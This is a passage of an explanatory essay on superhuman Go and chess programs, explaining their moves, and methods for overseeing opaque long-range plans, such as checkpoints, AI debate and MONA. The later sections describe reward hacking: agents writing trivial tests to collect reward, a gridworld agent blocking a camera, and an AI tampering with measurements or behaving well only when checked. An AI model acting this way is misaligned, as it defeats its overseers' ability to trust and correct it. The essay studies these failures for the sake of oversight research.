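A larger margin can also protect a program from its own errors. In the forum discussion *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, one player proposed choosing the move with the larger margin whenever two moves had nearly the same chance of winning, as a buffer against blind spots. A program that has overlooked a loss of 3 points will still win if it is 15 points ahead, but not if it is 1.5 ahead.

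### Winning against whom?

The chance of winning also depends on the opponent. Shin began each game with an estimated 99 per cent chance, but that estimate assumes that both sides play about as well as the program. He lost the first game, and Morse estimates that professionals with the same handicap win only about one in ten of their casual games against FineArt, another superhuman program.

AlphaGo's estimates had the same limitation. It had learned by playing against itself, so it probably acted as if Lee were another AlphaGo, as Yudkowsky pointed out. Against a person, the fighting move in the example might win 97 per cent of the time because the person would make mistakes in the complicated position that followed.

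KataGo has a separate mode for handicap games. It was trained by having copies that searched more play against copies that searched less. In this mode it tries aggressive moves that a weaker opponent may fail to answer. Morse says the organisers had turned this down for the match. Shin noticed the effect, saying afterwards that KataGo took no desperate risks even when behind.

He had drawn a different conclusion in the first game. KataGo's second stone was a very unusual approach to a corner. By Morse's account, Shin took it as a sign that the program was trying to exploit him instead of playing the best moves. He defended too cautiously, then attacked too hard to make up for it, and lost. Morse had also thought at first that the handicap mode was on. Both were strong players who knew KataGo well, and both apparently misjudged its aim from one strange move.

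### Familiar aims, judged better

AlphaGo's objective does not explain move 37 so well. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played the same move after one other exchange of stones. KataGo takes points into account, so the move was probably good by that measure too, and the professionals who doubted it had misjudged the position. The evidence is a short note from a company that sells Go analysis. KataGo also learned in much the same way as AlphaGo, so it could share some of AlphaGo's errors.

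A program can pursue aims that every trained player knows but weigh them better. Baker and Fan (2017) explained several of AlphaGo's odd moves this way in *Innovations of AlphaGo*. In one game, AlphaGo placed six stones in a row on the second line from the edge, which leads only to defeat according to a Go saying. The stones surrounded just 4 points of territory and made White stronger. According to Baker and Fan, they also kept White's stones separated, and AlphaGo then wore down White's *influence* from both sides until it had a winning advantage. Influence is the effect of stones on the area around them, which a player can later turn into territory or use in a fight. Separating the opponent's stones is an ordinary aim in Go, but AlphaGo gave up a surprising amount to achieve it.

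Morse also thinks the programs are ahead because of their judgement. He thinks Shin was better than KataGo at working out sequences of moves during their match. But Shin might estimate that one sequence left him 7 points ahead and another 9, in two completely different positions, and be unable to tell whether those estimates were right. A human player counts each side's territory and then guesses about the parts of the board that nobody has secured yet. KataGo's network combines everything into one far more accurate estimate.

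People have learned from the programs' moves, as we would expect if those moves rest on familiar aims. One of AlphaGo's new ideas was to invade a corner very early in the game. Textbooks had advised against this because the usual sequence gave the opponent too much influence outside the corner. AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges, which gave the opponent less influence. By April 2017, at least one professional had tried the idea in an official game, and Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's best players, had won with another of AlphaGo's variations.

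The change appears across professional Go. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study that used a superhuman program to rate more than 5.8 million moves professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. Players' decisions improved after such programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same position, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

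Part of this improvement may come from memorisation. In his second game against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo followed a standard sequence from the AI era for more than 50 moves without an error, which settled a quarter of the board. A player can memorise such a sequence without knowing the reason for each stone. A superhuman program will also give higher ratings to a player who copies superhuman programs. So the study shows that people could use what the machines had found, but it can't show that the machines found it by pursuing aims people recognise.

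### Aims that people had no name for

Some strange moves may serve subgoals that human players had never thought of. AlphaGo's version of the corner invasion left the corner unsettled, so it could later either escape along the side or finish the usual sequence. Before the programs, players tended to think a standard corner sequence should be completed. Morse says they have since learned that either side can break off any such sequence at any point if something elsewhere on the board matters more. Keeping both options open for now could well be a subgoal, and players can now adopt it.

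It is harder to say whether the program had such a purpose. Commentators attribute a purpose to a move after seeing it and what followed, and they can't always find one. In Fan, *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, two leading professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, assess an early exchange of stones from a game the program played against itself. They judge the exchange unusual but say it did not lose anything, which doesn't explain its purpose.

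A more revealing example from Morse is a game that KataGo played against itself, in which he thought one side had overlooked a clever tactical move about 50 moves ahead. The person who ran the game checked the program's records and found that KataGo had allowed for the move. It chose that line because, in Morse's words, this was "the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point".

Choosing the complicated line could reflect a subgoal, "make the game complicated", but a flat search would make the same choice if it gave the simple line a 2 per cent chance of winning and the complicated one 10 per cent. The evidence fits both explanations, as it does for the towers in OpenAI Five's memory. Researchers could try to decide between them by extracting concepts from the network and testing whether they affect its moves.

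### Mistakes that looked like strategy

Other strange moves were bad. AlphaGo's error at move 79 may have come from its search, which, like AlphaZero's, favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability. If all replies look equally good, a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is first simulated only after roughly 10,000 other simulations. AlphaGo may therefore have examined Lee's move 78 very little before he played it.

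Wang, Gleave and colleagues exposed the most systematic errors in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by training programs solely to beat KataGo. These attackers won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they did not play Go well. They led it into serious blunders. The best-known occur when KataGo's stones form a ring around an enemy group while other enemy stones surround the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe for too long and then loses all of it. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without computer help.

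Yudkowsky's argument implies that an efficient player has no systematic weakness that people can know about in advance. KataGo has one, because it overrates enclosed rings. A spectator who knows this can predict its blunder in a ring position, which someone who assumes that every move leads to a win would miss.

Further training has not clearly solved the problem. Wang and colleagues found that the central weakness remained in versions of KataGo trained to resist their attack. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: extra training on positions constructed by hand, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained against it. Morse said in 2026 that the most obvious versions of the attack no longer worked against KataGo, though he gave no win rates. He expects many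 other weaknesses exist, most of them harder for people to understand. Shin did not use any of these attacks in his match.

When a professional calls a superhuman program's move a mistake, Yudkowsky advises siding with the program, which is good advice on average. Suppose the program makes one serious error in 200 moves, and the professional objects to 90 per cent of its errors and 5 per cent of its good moves. Over 200 moves, the professional will make about 0.9 correct objections and 10 mistaken ones, so an objection is right about one time in twelve. But if the program errs half the time in a certain kind of position, the same professional's objections there are right about 95 per cent of the time. Whether spectators should side with the program therefore depends on whether anyone has found out where it is weak.

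### How little of this carries over from Go

Go suits an agent without explicit subgoals unusually well. The rules are known, both players see the whole board, and games are short enough for a program to learn from millions of them. Long-range estimates were the weak point of the flat robot planners, but in Go they are good enough for a program to beat every human player, except in unusual cases such as the ring positions.

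Someone planning a new hospital has none of these advantages. Important facts are hidden, nobody can exactly simulate ten years of construction and politics, and the planner can't build the hospital a million times to see which first steps lead to a good one. AlphaGo's success can't show that an agent could learn an accurate enough value function for such a plan. AlphaGo also had a fully specified goal from the start. Hassabis wrote in 2026 that true invention would take something more than a new strategy for Go, such as inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go.

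Yudkowsky expected plans in the wider world to be even harder to understand than AlphaGo's moves. He imagined people in the eleventh century looking at the design of an air conditioner and not seeing why it should cool a house, because they did not know how pressure and heat are related. He may well be right, but the air conditioner still works through intermediate steps. It compresses a gas, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then lets the fluid expand and cool. An engineer would describe each step as something the machine has to achieve before the room gets colder.

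## Explaining a move whose reason lies far ahead

An engineer can explain an air conditioner step by step, but a Go program gives only a number, such as its estimate that a move wins 61 per cent of the time. A player gets no explanation from this to remember for the next game or to weigh against a doubt. If the player's own move is rated at 58 per cent, the difference does not show what is wrong with that move.

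*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess position in which the reason for a move appears only several moves later. A grandmaster playing White put a bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The resulting position is the same except that Black's pawn is now on h6. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. Here it leaves White better because the pawn on h6 makes Black's king vulnerable, whereas White would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

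A player who knows this understands what the detour makes possible and why the natural move is worse, and can work out when the advice would change. If Black's pawn already stood on h6, there would be no pawn move to provoke, and the pawn could take the bishop on g5.

### The expected line of play

Chess engines usually print the line of play they expect, called the *principal variation*, next to their evaluation. A player can go through it move by move, but it is only one of many possible continuations, and the game will probably soon depart from it.

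The line can also leave out the threat that makes the move good, because a strong opponent will avoid it. If Black saw the queen sacrifice coming and played something else, the expected line would show a bishop reaching e3 by a detour but not the reason for the detour.

A written explanation can fill part of this gap. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) joins Leela's chess network to a small language model. The combined model, QUEEN, gives a move, an expected line and some prose about both, including the faults of other moves. In training, QUEEN analyses the positions after its best candidate moves, combines these analyses into one explanation of the current position, and learns to produce that explanation directly. This resembles the Bellman equation, with a written account of each position in place of a value.

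Seven rounds of this raised QUEEN's estimated rating from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster rating of 2730 on Lichess. Its advice is therefore usually worth considering. Other language models judged its explanations nearly as coherent as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model.

### Comparing what follows two moves

A player often wants to know what was wrong with a different move. *Contrastive rollouts* answer this question by continuing the game from both moves and comparing the resulting positions. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, do this with the chess engine Stockfish. They collect positions from several plausible continuations of each move, then look for a *motif*, a yes-or-no property that holds after the better move but not after the worse one.

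Many irrelevant properties pass that test. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the two sets of positions but did little to explain why one side was ahead. Press and Golubev therefore added a third set, in which play began with the better move but the side with the advantage later lost it by playing a weaker move. Black still had a pawn on d6 in those positions, so the motif failed. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three sets.

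Language models did badly when they had to propose motifs directly from a few example positions. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1 per cent over 100 chess positions. One motif from Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook.

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, has a language model write motifs in advance as short programs. Using a collection of 200,000 positions, it keeps the motifs that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones. "Ahead in material", for instance, holds in 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones. To explain a move, BinProp picks motifs that are useful in general and also fit the continuations at hand. With this method, Fable 5 scored 29.6 per cent in chess, and its score in Go rose from 15.9 to 31.4 per cent. The motifs that various models found in Go concerned territory and groups of stones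 in danger of capture.

These scores are still low, since tossing a coin for every position would average about 35 per cent on the same measure. A fixed rule differs from a coin because the positions in a set resemble one another, so the rule tends to be right or wrong about most of them together. The comparison between the two methods is therefore still informative, but few of the motifs can have been reliable.

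Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations from the two methods without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, 48.5 to 70.9, includes 50 per cent, so they may have had no real preference. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63 per cent of the time.

If a motif is written as a program, anyone can run it on a new position to see whether it applies. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from single properties to whole strategies, which it learns as executable programs for chess and grid tasks. According to Press and Golubev, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead turned engine lines into written plans and tested whether people and language models could still use a plan when the opponent replied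 differently. This is a good test of whether an explanation covers more than one possible continuation.

### Human ideas in AlphaZero's network

A probe can show whether a network contains an idea that people already use. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, wrote chess concepts as short functions, such as one that returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops. They trained linear probes to predict each function's output from AlphaZero's activations, at every layer and at many stages of training. They also ran the usual checks by probing the raw position and an untrained network.

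AlphaZero was trained without human games, but the researchers could use the probes to detect many human concepts in it, at least in part. Many of these concepts became detectable only after about 32,000 training steps. The researchers also predicted the network's value estimates from piece counts alone, and the weights they found for the pieces settled near the values beginners learn.

AlphaZero and people therefore share some concepts, but the probes could find only those that somebody had already written down. McGrath and colleagues also searched for patterns without labels, and most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. One human concept, Stockfish's measure of threats, at first became easier to read from the network's activations, then became harder to read as AlphaZero grew stronger.

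Finding a concept in a position doesn't explain a move either. Press and Golubev tested a 2025 method by Kim and colleagues, which reads concepts from Leela's network and gives the most relevant ones to a language model to write commentary. It scored 5.1 per cent, barely better than the language model alone. For one knight move, the method's comment was that the knight was now in the centre, while BinProp combined material, king safety and attacking pressure.

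### Finding concepts that have no name

Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people might not have. They started from positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, since the stronger version had presumably learned something there that the weaker one lacked. In each position, the tree search produces a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, the *concept vector*, that solves

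minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the list at the same point in a rejected one. The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong all along the preferred line. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed it. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. (A vector of nothing but zeros satisfies the inequality as it stands, so a working version has to demand a difference above zero.)

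A vector that fits one position may mean nothing in others. One layer the researchers studied has 16,384 activations, which gives a vector many weights to adjust. If each line ran for 15 positions, the rejected lines would supply fewer than 200 inequalities, and some vector will almost always satisfy them. The researchers therefore discarded candidates that failed either of two tests.

The first was *teachability*. For each concept, they collected other positions in which the same vector separated the preferred line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. In the examples they report, the student learned as much about the concept from 50 passes through a small set of positions as from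 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

The second test was *novelty*. The researchers ran AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They then approximated v as closely as possible with k directions from one set, and again with k from the other:

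novelty = error with the human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions.

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts left after the first test. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the first test and 17 or 18 both. The measure shows that a pattern fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but some player may still have thought of it.

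### Four grandmasters before and after

The concepts had no names, so the researchers taught them through examples. Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, first attempted four puzzles per concept, covering three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

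| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On the concept behind the bishop detour, the player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. The players called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural".

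The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the counts imply at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, the gain is unlikely to be pure luck if the 13 results were independent. However, each player received a different set of concepts, so the study can't separate the effect of an easy concept from that of a quick learner. The researchers present it only as a proof of concept.

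The study's lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Every player saw AlphaZero's lines between the two rounds, and some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think top players are less susceptible to this effect because they already look for unobvious moves.

Their experiment with the student network did include a control, and its result strengthens the doubt. Students that trained on a concept's positions improved more than students that trained on random positions, even when tested on random positions. The students therefore learned some general chess skill from the selected positions as well as the concept, and the grandmasters could have done the same. To separate the two effects, researchers could teach each player one of two concepts, test the player on both, and switch the taught concept for the next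 player. If players improved only on the concept they had studied, a general habit of looking for odd moves could not explain the gain.

The method also finds only concepts that a weighted sum of activations can express. Suppose an attack works when exactly one of two files is open, and the network has one activation for each file, equal to 1 if that file is open. For any weights a and b, the score is a or b when one file is open, 0 when neither is, and a + b when both are. The two scores where the attack works have the same total as the two where it fails, so no choice of weights can put both working cases above both failing ones. The method can find this concept only if the network computes the combination as a separate activation.

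Go professionals have learned from AI programs without any such selection of examples. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) reports that their style has become more like the programs' as a result.

### Subgoals or signs of a good position

Schut and colleagues assume that a plan has "instrumental goals" along the way, such as winning a particular piece. Goals this specific to one position are subgoals. If the concept vectors represented such goals, the method would have found subgoals inside a program designed without them.

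A vector that only measured White's winning chances would also satisfy the inequalities, because AlphaZero prefers lines that it expects to win. The two tests do not rule out an ordinary feature of good positions either. An exposed enemy king in an unfamiliar setting, for example, could be teachable and more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, even if AlphaZero never aimed for it.

In the bishop example, an agent with a subgoal would decide to lure the pawn to h6 and then look for a move that does so. An agent without one would consider moving the bishop to g5, search the positions that follow, and find that those with the pawn on h6 have higher values. Both would play the same move. AlphaZero's tree search works like the agent without a subgoal, although the network that suggests moves might contain something like one.

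People describe such moves by their purposes. In another puzzle, AlphaZero retreated its queen to d2, and the grandmaster explained that this "stops Ne4 and protects f4" and helps a later pawn advance. Other players can learn from this explanation what the move is good for, but it is the grandmaster's interpretation and does not come from examining the network.

Changing the network would provide better evidence, as it did for the Sokoban agent. The 2023 preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tests whether amplifying a concept vector changes the move, but reports this test for themes that people had already labelled. Researchers could test the new concepts in the way suggested for OpenAI Five's memory, by strengthening the vector, blocking the usual route and seeing whether AlphaZero finds another.

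### When a convincing reason is not the cause

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the move. A good chess reason for a move can fail this test. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, one with a knight and one with a pawn, and many strong players consider them equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. In one run, the network gave the knight move a probability of 92.8 per cent and the pawn move 2.0 per cent, while in another the probabilities were 5.5 and 89.2 per cent.

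A commentator could defend either choice with sound arguments about the position. But those arguments would be equally available for both networks, so they cannot explain why one network strongly prefers the knight and the other the pawn. Some accident of training must be part of the cause. (These are the network's first guesses, which the tree search can still overrule.)

QUEEN raises the same difficulty in another form, because the program that picks the move also writes the reasons. In an abridged example from Bhaskar and colleagues, it names the best move and then justifies it. A justification written after the choice cannot have caused it, although the network may have worked out something similar beforehand. Bhaskar and colleagues assess QUEEN's explanations by its playing strength, its puzzle results and the coherence of its prose, but a program that made up reasons for good moves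 could do well on all three. Press and Golubev state that their score does not measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's reasoning.

A player who wants to improve may not need an explanation to give the program's actual reason, since the trick with the pawn on h6 works whether or not AlphaZero represents it as a trick. The actual reason matters more to someone who has to predict the program's next move, because a reason that did not cause the move is a poor guide to when the program will choose differently. We can test an explanation without looking inside the program by altering the position. If a commentator says that the program attacks because the enemy king is exposed, then covering the king should make the program less likely to attack. If it attacks just as readily, the move has some other cause.

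Faithfulness to the search is not enough either. At the speed AlphaZero reached against Stockfish, a complete record of one minute of its search would list 4.8 million positions, too many for any player to use. A short, faithful explanation can also be wrong. When KataGo overrates a ring of its own stones, its self-play rollouts will probably show the ring surviving. "The ring is safe" would then accurately explain why KataGo ignored the danger, but a player who believed it would lose the stones.

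## Checking a plan that rests on distant expected value

The person responsible for a plan sometimes has to accept or refuse it even though nobody can explain it in terms they can follow. The main argument for it may be its high expected value. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as with the robot planners' predictions, choosing the highest estimate tends to select one that is too optimistic.

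Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each of which would in fact succeed with probability 0.50. Its estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, so about two-thirds of them fall between 0.40 and 0.60. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, which gives the best-looking plan an estimate of about

0.50 + 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.75.

The plan still fails half the time. If the planner searched 10,000 plans, the highest estimate would rise to about 0.89, but the chosen plan would be no better.

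Real plans differ in quality, so picking the highest estimate does some good. Suppose the true probabilities vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 100 estimates is now about 0.78, and on average the chosen plan succeeds with probability

0.50 + [0.05² / (0.05² + 0.10²)] × (0.78 − 0.50) ≈ 0.56.

The fraction in brackets, here one-fifth, is the share of variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between the plans. Anyone who knows how large the errors usually are can make this correction, but hardly anyone knows this for a ten-year plan.

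A second estimate would expose the inflation if its errors were independent of those in the first. Running the same network again repeats its mistakes. Those mistakes tend to be largest for unusual plans, and a search for the highest estimate often selects such plans. In the discussion under Barak and Edelman's essay on long-term planning by AI, one of them gives the example of training a language model to score highly with a second model that predicts human ratings. The actual human ratings improve at first, but if the training goes too far, they get worse while the predicted ratings keep rising.

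According to the notes in *Panel Discussion*, the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio proposed at a 2026 workshop that a model estimate its own uncertainty, so that a planner can be more cautious where the model is unreliable. For example, the planner could subtract the uncertainty from each plan's estimated value. A plan rated 0.75 ± 0.15 would then score 0.60 and rank below one rated 0.68 ± 0.03, which scores 0.65. This method fails when the model's estimates are wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

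### Track record

The simplest check is to compare a planner's past estimates with what happened. If a planner gave each of 20 chosen plans a 0.75 chance of success and only ten succeeded, its estimates were probably too high, because correct estimates would lead to ten or fewer successes less than 2 per cent of the time. The comparison uses only plans that the planner chose, so it also detects the overestimation that comes from choosing plans with high estimates.

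Go suits this check well. Measuring a program's winning rate to within three percentage points takes about 1,000 games, and a program can play that many without harming anyone. Hospitals and company strategies produce few results, and those arrive late. Rare failures are even harder to rule out. After n successes and no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Thirty successful projects are therefore consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent, and ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 successes.

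The record also has to come from similar situations. KataGo's many wins did not reveal that it misjudged rings of stones, because its opponents had not tried to create them.

### Checkpoints and work that stands on its own

Barak and Edelman, writing when GPT-3 was a leading language model, argue that people will rarely gain much from a plan they cannot follow. They distinguish work that others can judge on its own merits from long-term strategy. Engineers can test a bridge's design before anyone builds it, even though the bridge has to stand for decades. But nobody can assess a strategy for a company or a country with confidence until it has run its course.

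They imagine two ways for a company to use AI. In the first, an AI adviser recommends single decisions, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and explains how each would improve something people can measure. In the second, an AI chief executive follows a strategy that has no short justification and pays off only if the company sticks with it. The company would have to trust the strategy blindly, as a chess player would have to trust a queen sacrifice justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies.

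Barak and Edelman think the second kind of strategy has little to offer outside games, because in a chaotic world forecasts get worse the further ahead they go, until the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 for cognitive ability, while those who became doctors averaged 7.4. The scores suggest that companies select leaders for more than intelligence. But the tests compared only humans, so they provide little evidence about a planner far outside the human range.

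In the discussion, one of the two authors suggested that whoever proposes a step should name in advance the measure it will improve. An engineer at Amazon might claim that new code will shorten the website's delay by a certain amount, and the company could then test the code against that claim. The engineer would not be allowed to justify the code with a story in which competitors respond, the company responds to them, and so on until it dominates the market.

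Such a *checkpoint* can be part of any plan, including one whose overall logic nobody follows. Its value depends on how often a bad plan would pass it. Suppose half of all proposed plans are good, and 90 per cent of good plans pass a checkpoint. If 60 per cent of bad plans pass too, passing raises the probability that a plan is good from 0.50 to only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60.

If only 20 per cent of bad plans pass a checkpoint, the probability that a plan which passes is good rises to 0.82. Many bad plans would probably pass a checkpoint such as "The project is within budget after three months". A checkpoint is more likely to screen out bad plans if it tests a surprising prediction that only the planner's theory would lead anyone to make.

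Checkpoints that people find natural can also reject good plans. A professional who required AlphaGo to be ahead in territory by move 100 might have stopped it during a game it was winning. The planner's own estimate could serve instead. If nothing but the final result counts and the estimates are accurate, then

V(now) = E[V(later)],

so the estimate should be as likely to drift up as down, allowing for the size of the moves. If a planner's estimates usually start at 0.75 and sink to 0.60 and then 0.50, they are too high at the start, and people can discover this before the plans end. But an error that lasts until the end, as KataGo's confidence in a ring nearly does, will pass this check.

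A critic of the essay doubted that companies would limit themselves to work they could judge. A company can assess an AI's code by reading it and the AI's reasons for it, or by running it and watching what users do in the first hour. The second method may well produce better code, so competition favours it. But an AI that learns from measured results may learn to tamper with the measurements.

Another participant expected companies to notice tampering because it would hurt their profits, much as a dishonest employee does. The critic agreed that it would probably affect profits somewhat, but feared that companies would train away the cases they caught without removing the tendency. A company could then end up with an AI that behaves well whenever the company can check. The two disagree largely about whether someone with a reason to stop the tampering would notice the damage early.

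### Letting an opponent choose the line

A checker with limited time has to choose which part of a plan to examine, and in a debate an opponent makes that choice. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI agents each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave more true and useful information, and that agent wins.

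Suppose Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that each side considered strongest. Similarly, a novice cannot judge one of AlphaZero's Go moves, but can ask a second copy to answer it, let the two play on, and count the score at the end.

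The method can find one false step in a very long calculation. Alice states the result after 1,024 steps and after 512. If the final result is wrong, Bob says which half contains the mistake, Alice states the result in the middle of that half, and so on. After ten rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. With perfect debaters, a judge who can check only small steps could in theory settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

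The search for a false step works less well when chance is involved. Alice could describe a future in which 20 events, each with a probability of one in three, turn out in her favour. No single event looks suspicious, but the chance of all 20 happening is about one in 3.5 billion. Bob could reply with an equally plausible future that ends badly, but a dishonest Bob could use the same reply against a fair forecast. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. It matters a great deal here because an expected value is an average over many possible futures, and a debate follows only one of them.

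"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each picture. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the true digit won, with the classifier's accuracy on randomly chosen pixels for comparison.

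| Pixels | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change the claim | Debate, liar states the claim first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

Much of the gain came from making the lying debater commit to one claim, as a checkpoint makes a planner do. The experiment also favoured honesty because a debater could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any.

Human judges bring their own beliefs to a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged claims about COVID-19 after an AI debate were right 70.1 per cent of the time. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests the opposite about AI judges. Debate raised the accuracy of its human judges from 41.3 to 57.6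 per cent. The study also presents a rise from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent on related topics as a benefit that carried over, but the test of that rise gave a p-value of 1.0, so it is no evidence of a benefit.

Earlier results were also mixed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews experiments in which a weak language model acted as judge. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was not clearly better than asking the judge directly. Debates about computer code in front of people who could not program gave mostly negative results. This is discouraging for anyone checking a plan that is too difficult for them, because they may already have all the relevant facts.

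Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), one study found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. But the advisers had to defend a wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that this requirement makes consultancy look worse than it should, and that letting the adviser choose its answer makes the comparison fairer.

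Judges also make mistakes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) warns that they may be unable to tell a long, complex and correct argument from a misleading one. The study therefore let judges state probabilities, so that a confused judge could report low confidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates how often a check passes a false claim from how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates are 20 and 5 per cent, a false claim has at most about a 25 per cent chance of passing one check and a 1.6 per cent chance of passing three. The figure for three checks assumes that errors are independent from one check to the next, but someone who misunderstands a plan is likely to make the same mistake each time.

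A debate also needs an opponent able to find the flaw, and two copies of KataGo would probably both have overlooked a doomed ring.

### Rewarding only steps an overseer can judge

*Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, changes which plans an agent learns in the first place. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the way ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a that maximises

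r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The second term lets the agent discover plans that no person would have thought of. It also lets the agent learn *multi-step reward hacks*, in which several steps together earn a high reward in a way the designers did not want. MONA replaces that term with an overseer's opinion:

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A(s, a) is how much the overseer thinks the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer gives this opinion without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still take steps toward a distant goal, but only because the overseer expects them to help.

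In the code-writing experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. Another model scored each test from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole task. The program received a reward from 0 to 1 based on how many of the ten tests it passed.

Suppose an agent writes tests and then a program, and each step is scored. Thorough tests and easy tests both score 1, but the program passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. Ordinary training uses the total score, which is 1.6 with thorough tests and 2 with easy ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's own score, which is 1 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to prefer either kind.

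Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with MONA and ten with ordinary training, using the same scores for both. The agents with ordinary training learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. They earned more of the measured reward than the MONA agents, but their programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

The second experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for every step. The episode was supposed to end after one box fell in, but it ended only if the camera saw the box fall. An agent could therefore block the camera with one box and push both into the hole. If the intended route takes 10 steps and the trick takes 25, the intended route earns 0.90 points and the trick earns 1.75.

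Agents that optimised over many steps learned the trick. With MONA, the overseer's opinion was the value of each position for an agent that behaved as intended. In the example, a step toward the hole leaves nine steps to go and scores −0.01 + 0.91 = 0.90. A step away from it leaves eleven and scores 0.88, so the agent never starts the trick. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's opinion, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do well. Even with large errors, it could optimise over enough steps to perform well but too few to learn the trick.

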